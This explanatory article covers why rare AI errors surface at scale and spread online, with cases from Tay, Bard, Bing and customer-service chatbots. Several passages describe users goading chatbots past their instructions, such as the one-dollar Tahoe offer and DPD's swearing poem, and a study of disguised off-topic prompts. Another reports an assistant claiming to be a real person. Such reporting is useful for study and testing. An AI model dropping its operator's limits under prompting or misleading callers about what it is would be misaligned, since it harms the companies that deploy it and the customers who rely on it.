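# How Rare AI Errors Are Found by Mass Audiences and Spread on Social Media

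## How rare AI outputs are found and spread

Chatbots, image generators and the AI-written summaries above search results all make mistakes. Most are too dull for anyone to mention, but occasionally one is so odd or harmful that a user posts a screenshot, and within days it reaches people who have never opened the product. Such a *viral failure* may be extremely rare in ordinary use, yet it may be all many people ever learn about how the product behaves.

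Audience size has a lot to do with how rare AI errors are found, because with enough users, a failure that no tester saw can turn up on the first day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry put the figure at 1.2 billion (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Fry also said that ChatGPT handles about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

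### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot's text comes from a large language model, a program that writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Two people who type the same question get separate random picks, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer.

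Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

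The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server happens to be can therefore tip a close call between two tokens. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical. (That makes a system repeatable. It does nothing to make it right.)

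Both birthplaces are correct, as Queens is part of New York City, but the minority answer is a fair example of a rare output. It appeared in 0.8% of runs, so someone who asked ten times would most likely never have seen it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term *elicitation probability* for the chance that a fixed query produces a given unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. They found that this probability is small but nonzero for many queries, often under 1%, so even a request that the model nearly always refuses will sometimes be answered.

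If a query produces a bad answer 1% of the time, a reporter who retypes the query to check a screenshot has a 99% chance of seeing a good answer. A good answer therefore doesn't prove that the screenshot was forged or that the company has fixed the problem.

### Error rates and the query distribution

An *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong over a stated set of queries. People often quote the rate without the set, which is a mistake because the same system can have very different error rates on different sets. The set that matters for the public is the *query distribution*, meaning the mix of inputs the product receives and how often each kind occurs.

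Suppose a chatbot gets 1 in 1,000 everyday questions wrong and 1 in 5 trick questions wrong. If trick questions make up 1 in 10,000 of the questions people ask, its overall error rate is about 0.1%. On a test where half the questions are trick questions, its error rate is about 10%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, shows the effect with real models. The researchers collected widely shared social-media posts that showed AI models making elementary errors, then wrote 544 prompts of the same kinds that most people find easy. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question,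 those five averaged 85.8%. Because the prompts were selected for making models fail, the single-try error rate of 2% to 4% can't be used to estimate the error rate in everyday use.

Testers usually pick prompts because they are difficult, dangerous or hostile, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The research paper behind that post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, concludes that most such tests give limited evidence about how often unwanted behaviour will occur after release.

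### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the chance that a query from the product's real mix ends in some particular failure, and let N be the number of queries. The expected number of failures is

Np.

The chance of seeing at least one takes one more step. Each query escapes the failure with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent of each other, all N escape it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

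1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take a failure that strikes one query in a million:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically certain |

A *tail failure* is a failure so rare that a test set of ordinary size will probably not contain one. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a company that runs 10,000 test queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public sends 100 million queries after launch, the company should expect about 100 cases. The testers may have worked honestly and well and still missed the failure because their test was too small.

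Real test sets are often smaller than the one in the example. Jones and colleagues put the typical size at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day for models in public use. At one billion a day, the one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times daily. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives the example of a jailbreak, which is a prompt that someone writes to get a model past its safeguards. Testers might try one thousands of times and conclude that it is useless, and it could still work somewhere in a million attempts by the public. (The research itself proposes a way to forecast such risks from small tests.)

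The first formula, Np, holds whether or not failures are independent, but the second holds only if they are. Real failures can cluster; for example, a faulty update may break the same kind of answer for everyone on the same afternoon. When failures cluster, the chance of seeing at least one is lower than the second formula gives, but when any occur, there are more of them.

The formula above assumes that every query has the same chance of failing. In the general version that Jones and colleagues use, query number i has its own elicitation probability p_i, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N). An average failure rate of one in a million could therefore mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, or that one query in a million goes wrong every time. The expected number of failures is the same, but once somebody posts a failure, other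 people can reproduce it in the second situation and almost never in the first. Jones and colleagues report that risk is often concentrated in the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which is closer to the second situation.

### From output to headline

After an AI system fails on a query, someone has to notice the failure and post it. Other people then share the post, the press reports it, and the company responds. Most failures drop out somewhere along this chain, and the steps at which they drop out are collectively called *selection*. As a result, the errors that reach strangers are an unrepresentative sample of the errors the system makes.

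AI errors can be hard to notice because people have to know what the right output would have been. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) retells the case of a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, and learned only after launch that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Anyone who worships in a mosque would spot that error at once, but a slightly wrong date in a tidy paragraph can go unnoticed for a very long time.

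The errors that people post and share are an even narrower class. When Kelly and colleagues chose prompts for their benchmark, they applied three "virality criteria": the failure had to be simple to explain, the task had to require no special knowledge, and the mistake had to look absurd coming from such a capable system. The researchers set these working criteria themselves and did not measure whether posts that meet them spread further, but the criteria seem roughly accurate as a description of the screenshots that do spread.

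Sharing one AI error can also expose another. In 2020 a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself with a Black colleague, whom Zoom's software had failed to recognise and had erased from a video call. Twitter's automatic cropping then showed only Madland in the preview. He posted that too, and other users uploaded their own pictures to see whom the algorithm would cut out, comparing results and arguing over the pattern. Twitter said it had tested the service for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues divide episodes like this into four phases (initiation, raising awareness, forming and testing hypotheses, and remediation) and observe that some end before remediation.

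In the third phase, a failure has become famous and people go looking for more like it, so a larger share of queries are ones that cause errors. If a viral post raises the share of trick questions put to the imaginary chatbot from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its error rate roughly triples, from 0.1% to 0.3%, even though the system has not changed.

### Who finds the failures

People find some failures during ordinary use, without looking for errors. A programmer, Alciné, uploaded photographs to Google Photos and found that the app had labelled his Black friends "gorillas". A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people of certain countries, including Lebanon.

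In *probing*, users deliberately try inputs to see whether the system will fail, as the Twitter users who uploaded test pictures did. Sometimes outsiders build a tool for this, such as ImageNet Roulette, a web tool by the artists and researchers Crawford and Paglen that let anyone submit pictures to an image-labelling model and see the labels it produced.

*Outside experts* also look for errors, by checking a system methodically. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), following Metaxa and colleagues, defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its outputs to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. The paper also warns that experts miss failures that arise, or look harmful, only in settings they did not think of.

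Finding an error by chance often leads to deliberate testing. Buolamwini, a researcher, found that facial-analysis software failed to detect her face, and went on to measure how accurate several commercial systems were across genders and skin tones.

How a failure is found affects what can be concluded about its frequency. A failure found in ordinary use shows that at least some ordinary queries trigger it. Probing can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often people who aren't trying to cause one would encounter it. Only a methodical check produces an error rate, and that rate applies only to the queries the experts chose.

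Shen and colleagues argue that everyday users are good at finding what formal audits overlook, and their 15 cases offer some support. But they drew these cases from ones they already knew and from keyword searches of news and social media, so the sample includes only failures that users noticed and that then spread. This method cannot show how many serious failures users miss.

### Tests before launch

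*Launch testing* is all the checks a company makes before releasing a product or update to the general public. Three kinds come up often.

A *random-sample test* runs the system on queries drawn at random from real or expected use, so its error rate is an estimate of the rate in actual use. However, it can miss rare failures. OpenAI concedes that a sample of a million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million, and by the formula above, the chance is about 10%.

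*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail. It can find failures that a random sample would almost never contain, but it doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use because the testers choose inputs to cause failures.

In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a product to a small share of users, then expands access in steps. If a product will receive 100 million queries a day at full release, giving it to 1% of users produces about a million queries on the first day. That is enough to expect one instance of a one-in-a-million failure, but the company will learn of it only if someone notices and reports it.

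### An early precedent: Tay

Every step of the chain was visible in March 2016, years before ChatGPT. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched a chatbot named Tay on a Wednesday, and the company was apologising by Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Tay had a Twitter account and wrote like a young American woman, and Microsoft meant its replies to be entertaining. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, and Microsoft shut it down.

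On the Thursday, a Microsoft spokesperson first blamed the tweets on "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and that the tweets did not represent how Microsoft had designed Tay.

In this account, Microsoft puts much of the blame on the users. Shen and colleagues instead emphasize that people used the system in ways its developers had not foreseen. The two accounts are compatible. Any chatbot open to all of Twitter would receive queries from hostile users, so a test that left them out would have measured the error rate for a less hostile group than the one Tay would face. Tay was also set up to learn from its conversations, so each round of probing could both expose a bad reply and make the next one more likely, including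 for people who had only come to chat.

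## The factual error in Google's Bard demonstration, February 2023

Google built the chatbot Bard to compete with ChatGPT. Unlike Tay, which went wrong in conversation with the public, Bard became notorious before its release because of one sentence in an advertisement.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared an internal "code red" to speed up its own AI products, according to CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in a blog post, *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). He wrote that "trusted testers" would get the chatbot first and the general public a few weeks later, and promised answers that would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". The post included a short looping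 animation of Bard answering a question, and Google put the same recording on Twitter, according to Gizmodo.

### The question about the telescope

In the recording, a user asks Bard which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Webb is a NASA observatory that launched in December 2021. Digital Trends' *Oops — Google Bard AI demo is disproven by the first search result* lists the three bullet points in Bard's answer. The first was about galaxies nicknamed "green peas", the second was about images of galaxies more than 13 billion years old, and the third was the statement that Webb "took the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

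Howell (2023), in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*, judged the first two points correct, but the third was wrong. Astronomers took the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system, in 2004 with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile. The planet, 2M1207b, orbits a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine as a star does. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, pointed out that astronomers confirmed in 2005 that it was a planet.

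The false claim is close to a true one. In September 2022, Webb took *its* first picture of an exoplanet, HIP 65426 b. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* attributes Bard's mistake to phrasing. Bard may have garbled a report of that picture, or it may have repeated someone else's mistake, a possibility Griffin (2023) also raised in *How one answer from Google's AI wiped $100 billion off its value*.

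### Who noticed

Astronomers were the first to notice the error. On 7 February, the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay posted a correction citing the 2004 discovery, and Android Authority's *Google's Bard AI stumbles out of the gate* (2023) reproduces the dated post. Isabel Angelo, a doctoral student in astrophysics, posted another correction the same day. According to Newser's *Google's AI Chatbot Delivers Wrong Answer in Demo*, Bruce Macintosh, director of the University of California Observatories, tweeted as "someone who imaged an exoplanet 14 years before JWST was launched".

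These people already knew the right answer, but anyone else could have found it in seconds. Angelo said that a simple Google search would have shown the claim to be false, and Digital Trends found that NASA's page on 2M1207b was the top result for "first photo of an exoplanet".

Press coverage of the error began on Wednesday 8 February. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) describes the news agency as the first to point it out. Reuters was probably the first news outlet to do so, but astronomers had tweeted about the error a day earlier. The Reuters story brought it to investors' attention, and people had viewed the ad more than a million times by the time the story was written.

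### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares closed at $99.37 that Wednesday, down 7.68%, according to Entrepreneur. They fell as much as 9% during the day, and Reuters reported that trading volume was nearly three times its 50-day average. The company lost more than $100 billion in market value, and a Bloomberg story in Time called the day the stock's worst in more than three months. The 7.68% loss at the close contradicts the statement in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) that the price had balanced out by then.

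KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* reports a further drop of just over 4% in the share price the next day, Thursday, and puts the two-day loss at about $160 billion.

### Did one wrong sentence cause it?

The timing of Alphabet's $100 billion fall in market value casts doubt on the many headlines that blamed it on the telescope error. The ad had been public since Monday and astronomers were correcting it on Tuesday, yet Alphabet's shares rose nearly 5% on Tuesday, according to Forbes' *Alphabet Stock Plunge Erases $100 Billion* (2023). Investors may not have heard about the mistake yet, but much of Wednesday's fall only cancelled Tuesday's rise. From Monday's close to Wednesday's, the shares lost a little over 3%.

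Investors had other reasons to sell on Wednesday. Google's launch event in Paris, which began at 8:30 a.m. US Eastern time, went badly. Futurum Group's *A Wild Week as Tech Giants Microsoft and Google Reveal AI-Powered Search* recounts that a presenter's demonstration failed because of a lost phone and that some viewers dropped out of the live stream. Executives gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of Google's search engine. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore saw "little incremental news" and a "perhaps rushed" look at Google's AI. CNBC reported that the shares slid during the event, and Forbes wrote that the plunge "worsened" after the Reuters story, which implies that it had already begun.

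On Tuesday, Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and some of the public could already use it. Microsoft's shares rose 4.2% that day and around 3% on Wednesday. Search advertising is Google's main business, so investors had reason to worry about a credible rival even without Bard's error.

Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate the return a share would have made on an ordinary day, usually from how the whole market moved, and subtract it from the actual return:

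abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If the market fell 1% and a share that normally moves in step with it fell 7.7% on the same day, the abnormal return would be −6.7%. This calculation removes the effect of the general market but does not separate the effects of two pieces of company news that came out on the same morning.

There seems to be no event study of the Bard error alone. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that such failures reduce market value on average, with accuracy failures reducing it most. The telescope error therefore plausibly did some harm to Alphabet's market value. But the study also found smaller declines for large firms than for small ones, and Alphabet was among the largest in the world.

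The same difficulty arises with later AI news. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports how technology shares moved after two Chinese model releases, but states that its figures are not estimates of causal effects because other important news came out on the same days. The difficulty is greater in Bard's case because the competing news was an event by the same company about the same product.

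Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on the day the error became news. The error probably made the loss larger, but nobody has shown by how much, so the $100 billion shouldn't be quoted as the cost of the error.

### The errors in Microsoft's Bing demonstration

Microsoft's demonstration on 7 February contained more errors than Google's ad, but hardly anyone noticed them for six days. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, published them the following Monday in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023). He told CNBC that he came across the errors by chance while closely comparing the two companies' presentations (*Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, carried by the South Western Times).

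The worst were in finance. A Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, had Bing summarise a quarterly report from the clothing retailer Gap and then compare it with one from a competitor, Lululemon. Many of the numbers did not match the reports:

| Item | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, sales outlook | growth in the low double digits | decline in the mid-single digits |
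| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

"Very cool. A massive time savings," Mehdi said of the Gap summary.

Bing had also criticised a cordless vacuum cleaner for its short cord, citing an article that did not contain that criticism. Brereton acknowledged that a corded model with the same name exists. Bing also recommended a Mexico City nightclub as popular with young people, though Brereton could find no review of it more recent than 2016.

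Kelly reported in *Microsoft's Bing AI demo called out for several errors* that Microsoft's shares were "essentially flat" on the Tuesday after Brereton's post. Microsoft replied that it expected the system to make mistakes during the preview and wanted feedback to improve it.

Microsoft's share price offers weak evidence that the error alone did not cause Alphabet's shares to fall. If wrong answers in a demonstration were enough to lower a share price, Microsoft's should have fallen further than Alphabet's. The evidence is weak because it compares only two companies on two different days.

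One reason for the difference may be that the Bard error was much easier to pass on. It was a short, false claim that people could refute with Google's own search engine, and it fits fairly well the "virality criteria" that Kelly and colleagues used to choose prompts for *Humanity's First Exam*. Viewers could see that Bing had Gap's operating margin wrong only if they opened an earnings report and knew the difference between adjusted and unadjusted figures. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, adds that people tend to trust well-written answers, so mistakes at a public event can go unnoticed for days.

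Google also had a dominant search business to lose, while Microsoft had a small one to build up. Microsoft had lowered expectations beforehand. Mehdi had said at the launch that it would "make our share of mistakes", and a notice in Bing told users to check the facts. By the time Brereton's post appeared, the story of the week was already that Google was rushing to catch up. He complained that everyone had "jumped on the Bing hype train" without checking anything. All of these explanations seem somewhat plausible, and the share prices can't show which mattered most.

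### A problem of exposure, not rarity

Bard's mistake was a common kind of failure, not a tail failure. Language models often state false things fluently, a fault known as hallucination, and Pichai acknowledged in April 2023 that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem" (Fortune, 2023). After Bard's release, finding its errors did not take many queries. In March, Fortune (2023) gave it practice maths questions for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and it got 50% to 75% of them wrong. It sometimes got a question right when the reporters asked again, as expected from a system that samples its answers. Exam questions are not typical of everyday queries, so these figures do not measure Bard's error rate in ordinary use.

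What made this error unusual was how many people saw it. In the previous section, Np was the expected number of failures among N queries. If an average of v people see each failure, the expected number of viewings is

Npv.

A single answer in Google's ad was viewed a million times. When people use a chatbot in private, each answer is viewed about once (v is about 1), so a one-in-a-million failure would reach a million views only after a trillion queries. At a billion queries a day, that would take nearly three years.

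The public did not find the error by using Bard, because only a small number of testers had access to it. Google chose the question and the answer and published both. By contrast, users chose the queries in two cases from 2024, the errors in AI Overviews and the images of people that Gemini generated before Google paused that feature.

The ad is very weak evidence of how often Bard was wrong. It shows only one answer, and a company normally picks an answer for an ad because it looks good. The error does suggest that whoever approved the ad either didn't check the third bullet point or checked it badly.

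Google could have caught the error easily, since the answer contained three claims that a person with a search engine could have checked in a few minutes. Testing Bard on a random sample of 10,000 queries would have given Google a decent estimate of its error rate but would not have corrected the ad. Microsoft could have caught the errors in its own demonstration almost as easily, because Brereton describes the demonstration as pre-recorded and the correct figures were in two public documents.

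A mistake in a first demonstration may do more damage than the same mistake later. The Kelley School of Business, writing about the Bard episode, cites research by Antino Kim and Jingjing Zhang, who found that errors early in people's use of an algorithm can do lasting harm to their trust in it. The finding doesn't directly cover most of the ad's viewers, who had never used Bard, but the wrong answer was the first Bard answer that many of them saw.

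### What Google announced about testing

After the error became news, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that it "highlights the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its Trusted Tester programme. The spokesperson said Google would combine outside feedback with its own internal testing. Pichai's post on Monday, which contained the wrong answer, had already announced the trusted testers and made the same promise in the same words.

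The programme was a staged rollout, which is a sensible way to learn about a chatbot's everyday failures before everyone has it, but it was a poor response to this failure. Neither the post nor the statement mentioned checking the outputs that Google itself published.

Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said a few days later that Google had hesitated to release a competitor to ChatGPT because of the risk of such mistakes. Google opened Bard to the public through a waitlist in March. Shortly before that, it had asked employees to try the chatbot, and one called it "a pathological liar", according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the AI Incident Database's record of the Bard case. In May, Google dropped the waitlist and opened Bard to everyone in more than 180 countries, as Fortune (2023) reported.

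By July, Bard's homepage carried a warning that it would not always be right. Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google in the UK, said that Bard was not really the place to look for specific information. She advised users to check its answers with a traditional search engine.

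## Customer-service chatbots: DPD, a Chevrolet dealer, Air Canada and Woolworths

Bard's wrong answer reached a million people because Google advertised it. But a chatbot's answer can become famous even if the company lacks Google's reach and the chatbot has few users. This happened to a Californian car dealer, the parcel firm DPD, Air Canada and the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, whose chatbots handled routine questions from customers.

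### A Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California, when he noticed a chat window "powered by ChatGPT". He wanted to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked it to write a Python program, and it did, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). White posted screenshots on the social network Mastodon. Hours later someone else copied them to X, formerly Twitter, where they went viral.

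Other people then began probing the chatbot. Chris Bakke, a technology executive, got the best-known result when he offered one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot accepted, adding, "That's a legally binding offer—no takesie backsies." According to Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar*, Bakke had goaded it into using those words. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* reports that another user got it to recommend a Ford truck.

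The dealership honoured none of the chatbot's offers, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1*, and Business Insider notes that the one-dollar deal was not legally binding. The news site Colombia One reports that Bakke's post received over 20 million views.

Fullpath supplied the chatbot. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz (2023), wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that people had made 3,000 attempts to get silly answers and that 99% of them had failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. By his figures, about 30 attempts succeeded, which was still enough for the chatbot to go viral over a weekend.

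The 99% figure probably overstates how well the chatbot kept to cars when White found it. His request for a program seems to have worked immediately. A Gizmodo reporter needed only "a brief period of prodding" to get another Chevrolet dealer's chatbot talking about Harry Potter and espionage. Horwitz does not define an attempt, and 99% is an average over everything people typed, so a plain request for a program might have worked nearly every time even if cruder pranks almost never did.

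### A poem against DPD

On 18 January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London pianist and conductor, was using DPD's chatbot to try to trace a missing parcel. The chatbot could not tell him anything about the parcel, pass him to a human or give him a phone number. Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024) quotes him as saying he was going "round and round in circles".

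He gave up and started to play with the chatbot. According to TIME, he asked it for a joke ("What do you call a fish with no eyes? Fsh!"), then for a poem about a useless chatbot, some swearing and some criticism of the company, and it provided them all. The poem ended with DPD shutting down and customers getting help from "a real person who knew what they were doing". *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot first said it was not allowed to swear, but then did.

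BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that one post had 800,000 views in 24 hours, while Zeus News gave the figure as a million. By Saturday it had 1.3 million, according to TIME. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update on the Thursday and that it had immediately switched off the AI part of the chat. By Monday the chatbot seemed to be back online. Beauchamp still had no parcel, and he joked on television that DPD might now be holding it hostage, according to Cyprus Mail.

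DPD's statement did not explain what the update had changed. If it had loosened the chatbot's restrictions, anyone who asked for a rude poem that day would probably have got one. The failure would then have been rare because few customers ask for poems, not because it happened at random.

### Why a parcel chatbot can write poems

A company that wants a chatbot usually adapts a general language model rather than training its own. It places a block of instructions, called a system prompt, before each customer's message. The system prompt might name the company, list the permitted topics and forbid swearing. The model then predicts each next token from both the instructions and the message.

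An instruction to discuss only parcels therefore makes a poem less probable, but the model can still write one. The customer's messages are part of the same text and can counteract the instruction. Beauchamp told the chatbot to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred".

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well such instructions hold. They wrote system prompts for 21 narrow assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each assistant received questions that belonged to its task, exam questions that plainly did not, and the same exam questions reworded to look as if they did. If A is the percentage of proper questions that an assistant accepts, and R is the percentage of off-topic questions that it refuses (averaged over the plain and disguised ones), its score is

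2AR / (A + R).

This is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low. A chatbot that refused everything would score zero.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
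| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a reminder of its instructions | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% | 71 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The results still show that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that a model can refuse almost every plain off-topic question but accept most disguised ones.

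Lei and colleagues also let five models answer one disguised off-topic question, then asked them more questions. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) had refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but after that first slip it refused only 53%. Two of the five models refused about as many plain questions as before, but all five refused far fewer disguised ones. Beauchamp's conversation similarly went from a harmless joke to a poem to swearing, and the earlier answers may well have made the later ones easier to get.

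These restrictions matter even for a chatbot with few users. Fullpath has variously reported thousands of chats and tens of thousands of shoppers a day across several hundred dealers, so a typical dealer may have had between ten and a hundred conversations daily. Someone could sample those conversations at random for months without finding a request for Python code. In the formula Npv from the Bard case, N was small and p was tiny for ordinary shoppers, but v, the number of people who saw the failure, was in the millions. p also rose once White's screenshots drew in pranksters.

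### Air Canada's answer about bereavement fares

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong but sensible-looking answer to a customer who was not trying to test it. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it accepts no such claims after travel.

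Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt then went to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The central issue was negligent misrepresentation. To prove it, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. On 14 February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found for Moffatt.

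Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In his view, a chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not, and shouldn't have to check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it had not given the tribunal a copy of them.

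Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. Based on the decision's own list of fares, charges and taxes, the damages should have been C$670.88, but two of its sums are off by C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. The ruling made international headlines, although Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. By then the chatbot's answer was 15 months old. As far as anyone knows, the screenshot had appeared only in Moffatt's emails and the case file.

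It is doubtful that this was a failure of AI, although many reports called it one. National Magazine, published by the Canadian Bar Association, quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company developed the chatbot before generative AI was available, but Ars Technica notes that the airline's chief information officer had described it in March 2023 as an AI "experiment". The tribunal heard no evidence on the point. The timing favours the spokesperson's account, since Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

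If the answer was a fixed text, the chatbot would have given it to everyone who asked the same question, so its elicitation probability would have been close to 1. Moffatt was probably not the only customer it misled. Others may have paid the full fare, been refused the discount and given up.

### Woolworths' assistant and its mother

Woolworths' customers also got strange answers without looking for them. In February 2026, people who phoned the supermarket about their orders reached Olive, an automated assistant that asked for their date of birth. One caller wanted to reschedule a delivery but was told that Olive's mother was born in the same year, according to the caller's 12 February post, which appears in CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*. Another heard about an uncle who was one of the first fuel cells, according to Mediaweek's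 *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026). On 24 February, a user on X wrote that Olive had told their mother it was a real person and recalled its own mother's "angry voice".

Wilson, in the newsletter The Sizzle, reports that Woolworths attributed Olive's family stories to intentional scripting, not AI hallucination. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a company statement that a team member had written a number of responses about birthdays several years earlier, to make Olive more personal, and that Woolworths had recently removed them. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that a date of birth triggered a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a set of rules that pairs inputs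 with prewritten replies. Woolworths had announced an upgrade of Olive with Google but had not yet launched it.

The company's explanation fits the lines about birth years well. It fits the angry voice and the claim to be human less well, but those two details came second-hand. It also doesn't explain why lines written years ago drew complaints only in 2026. One possible reason is that Olive now handles many of the company's phone calls, and callers can't skip a joke as easily as someone reading a chat window can.

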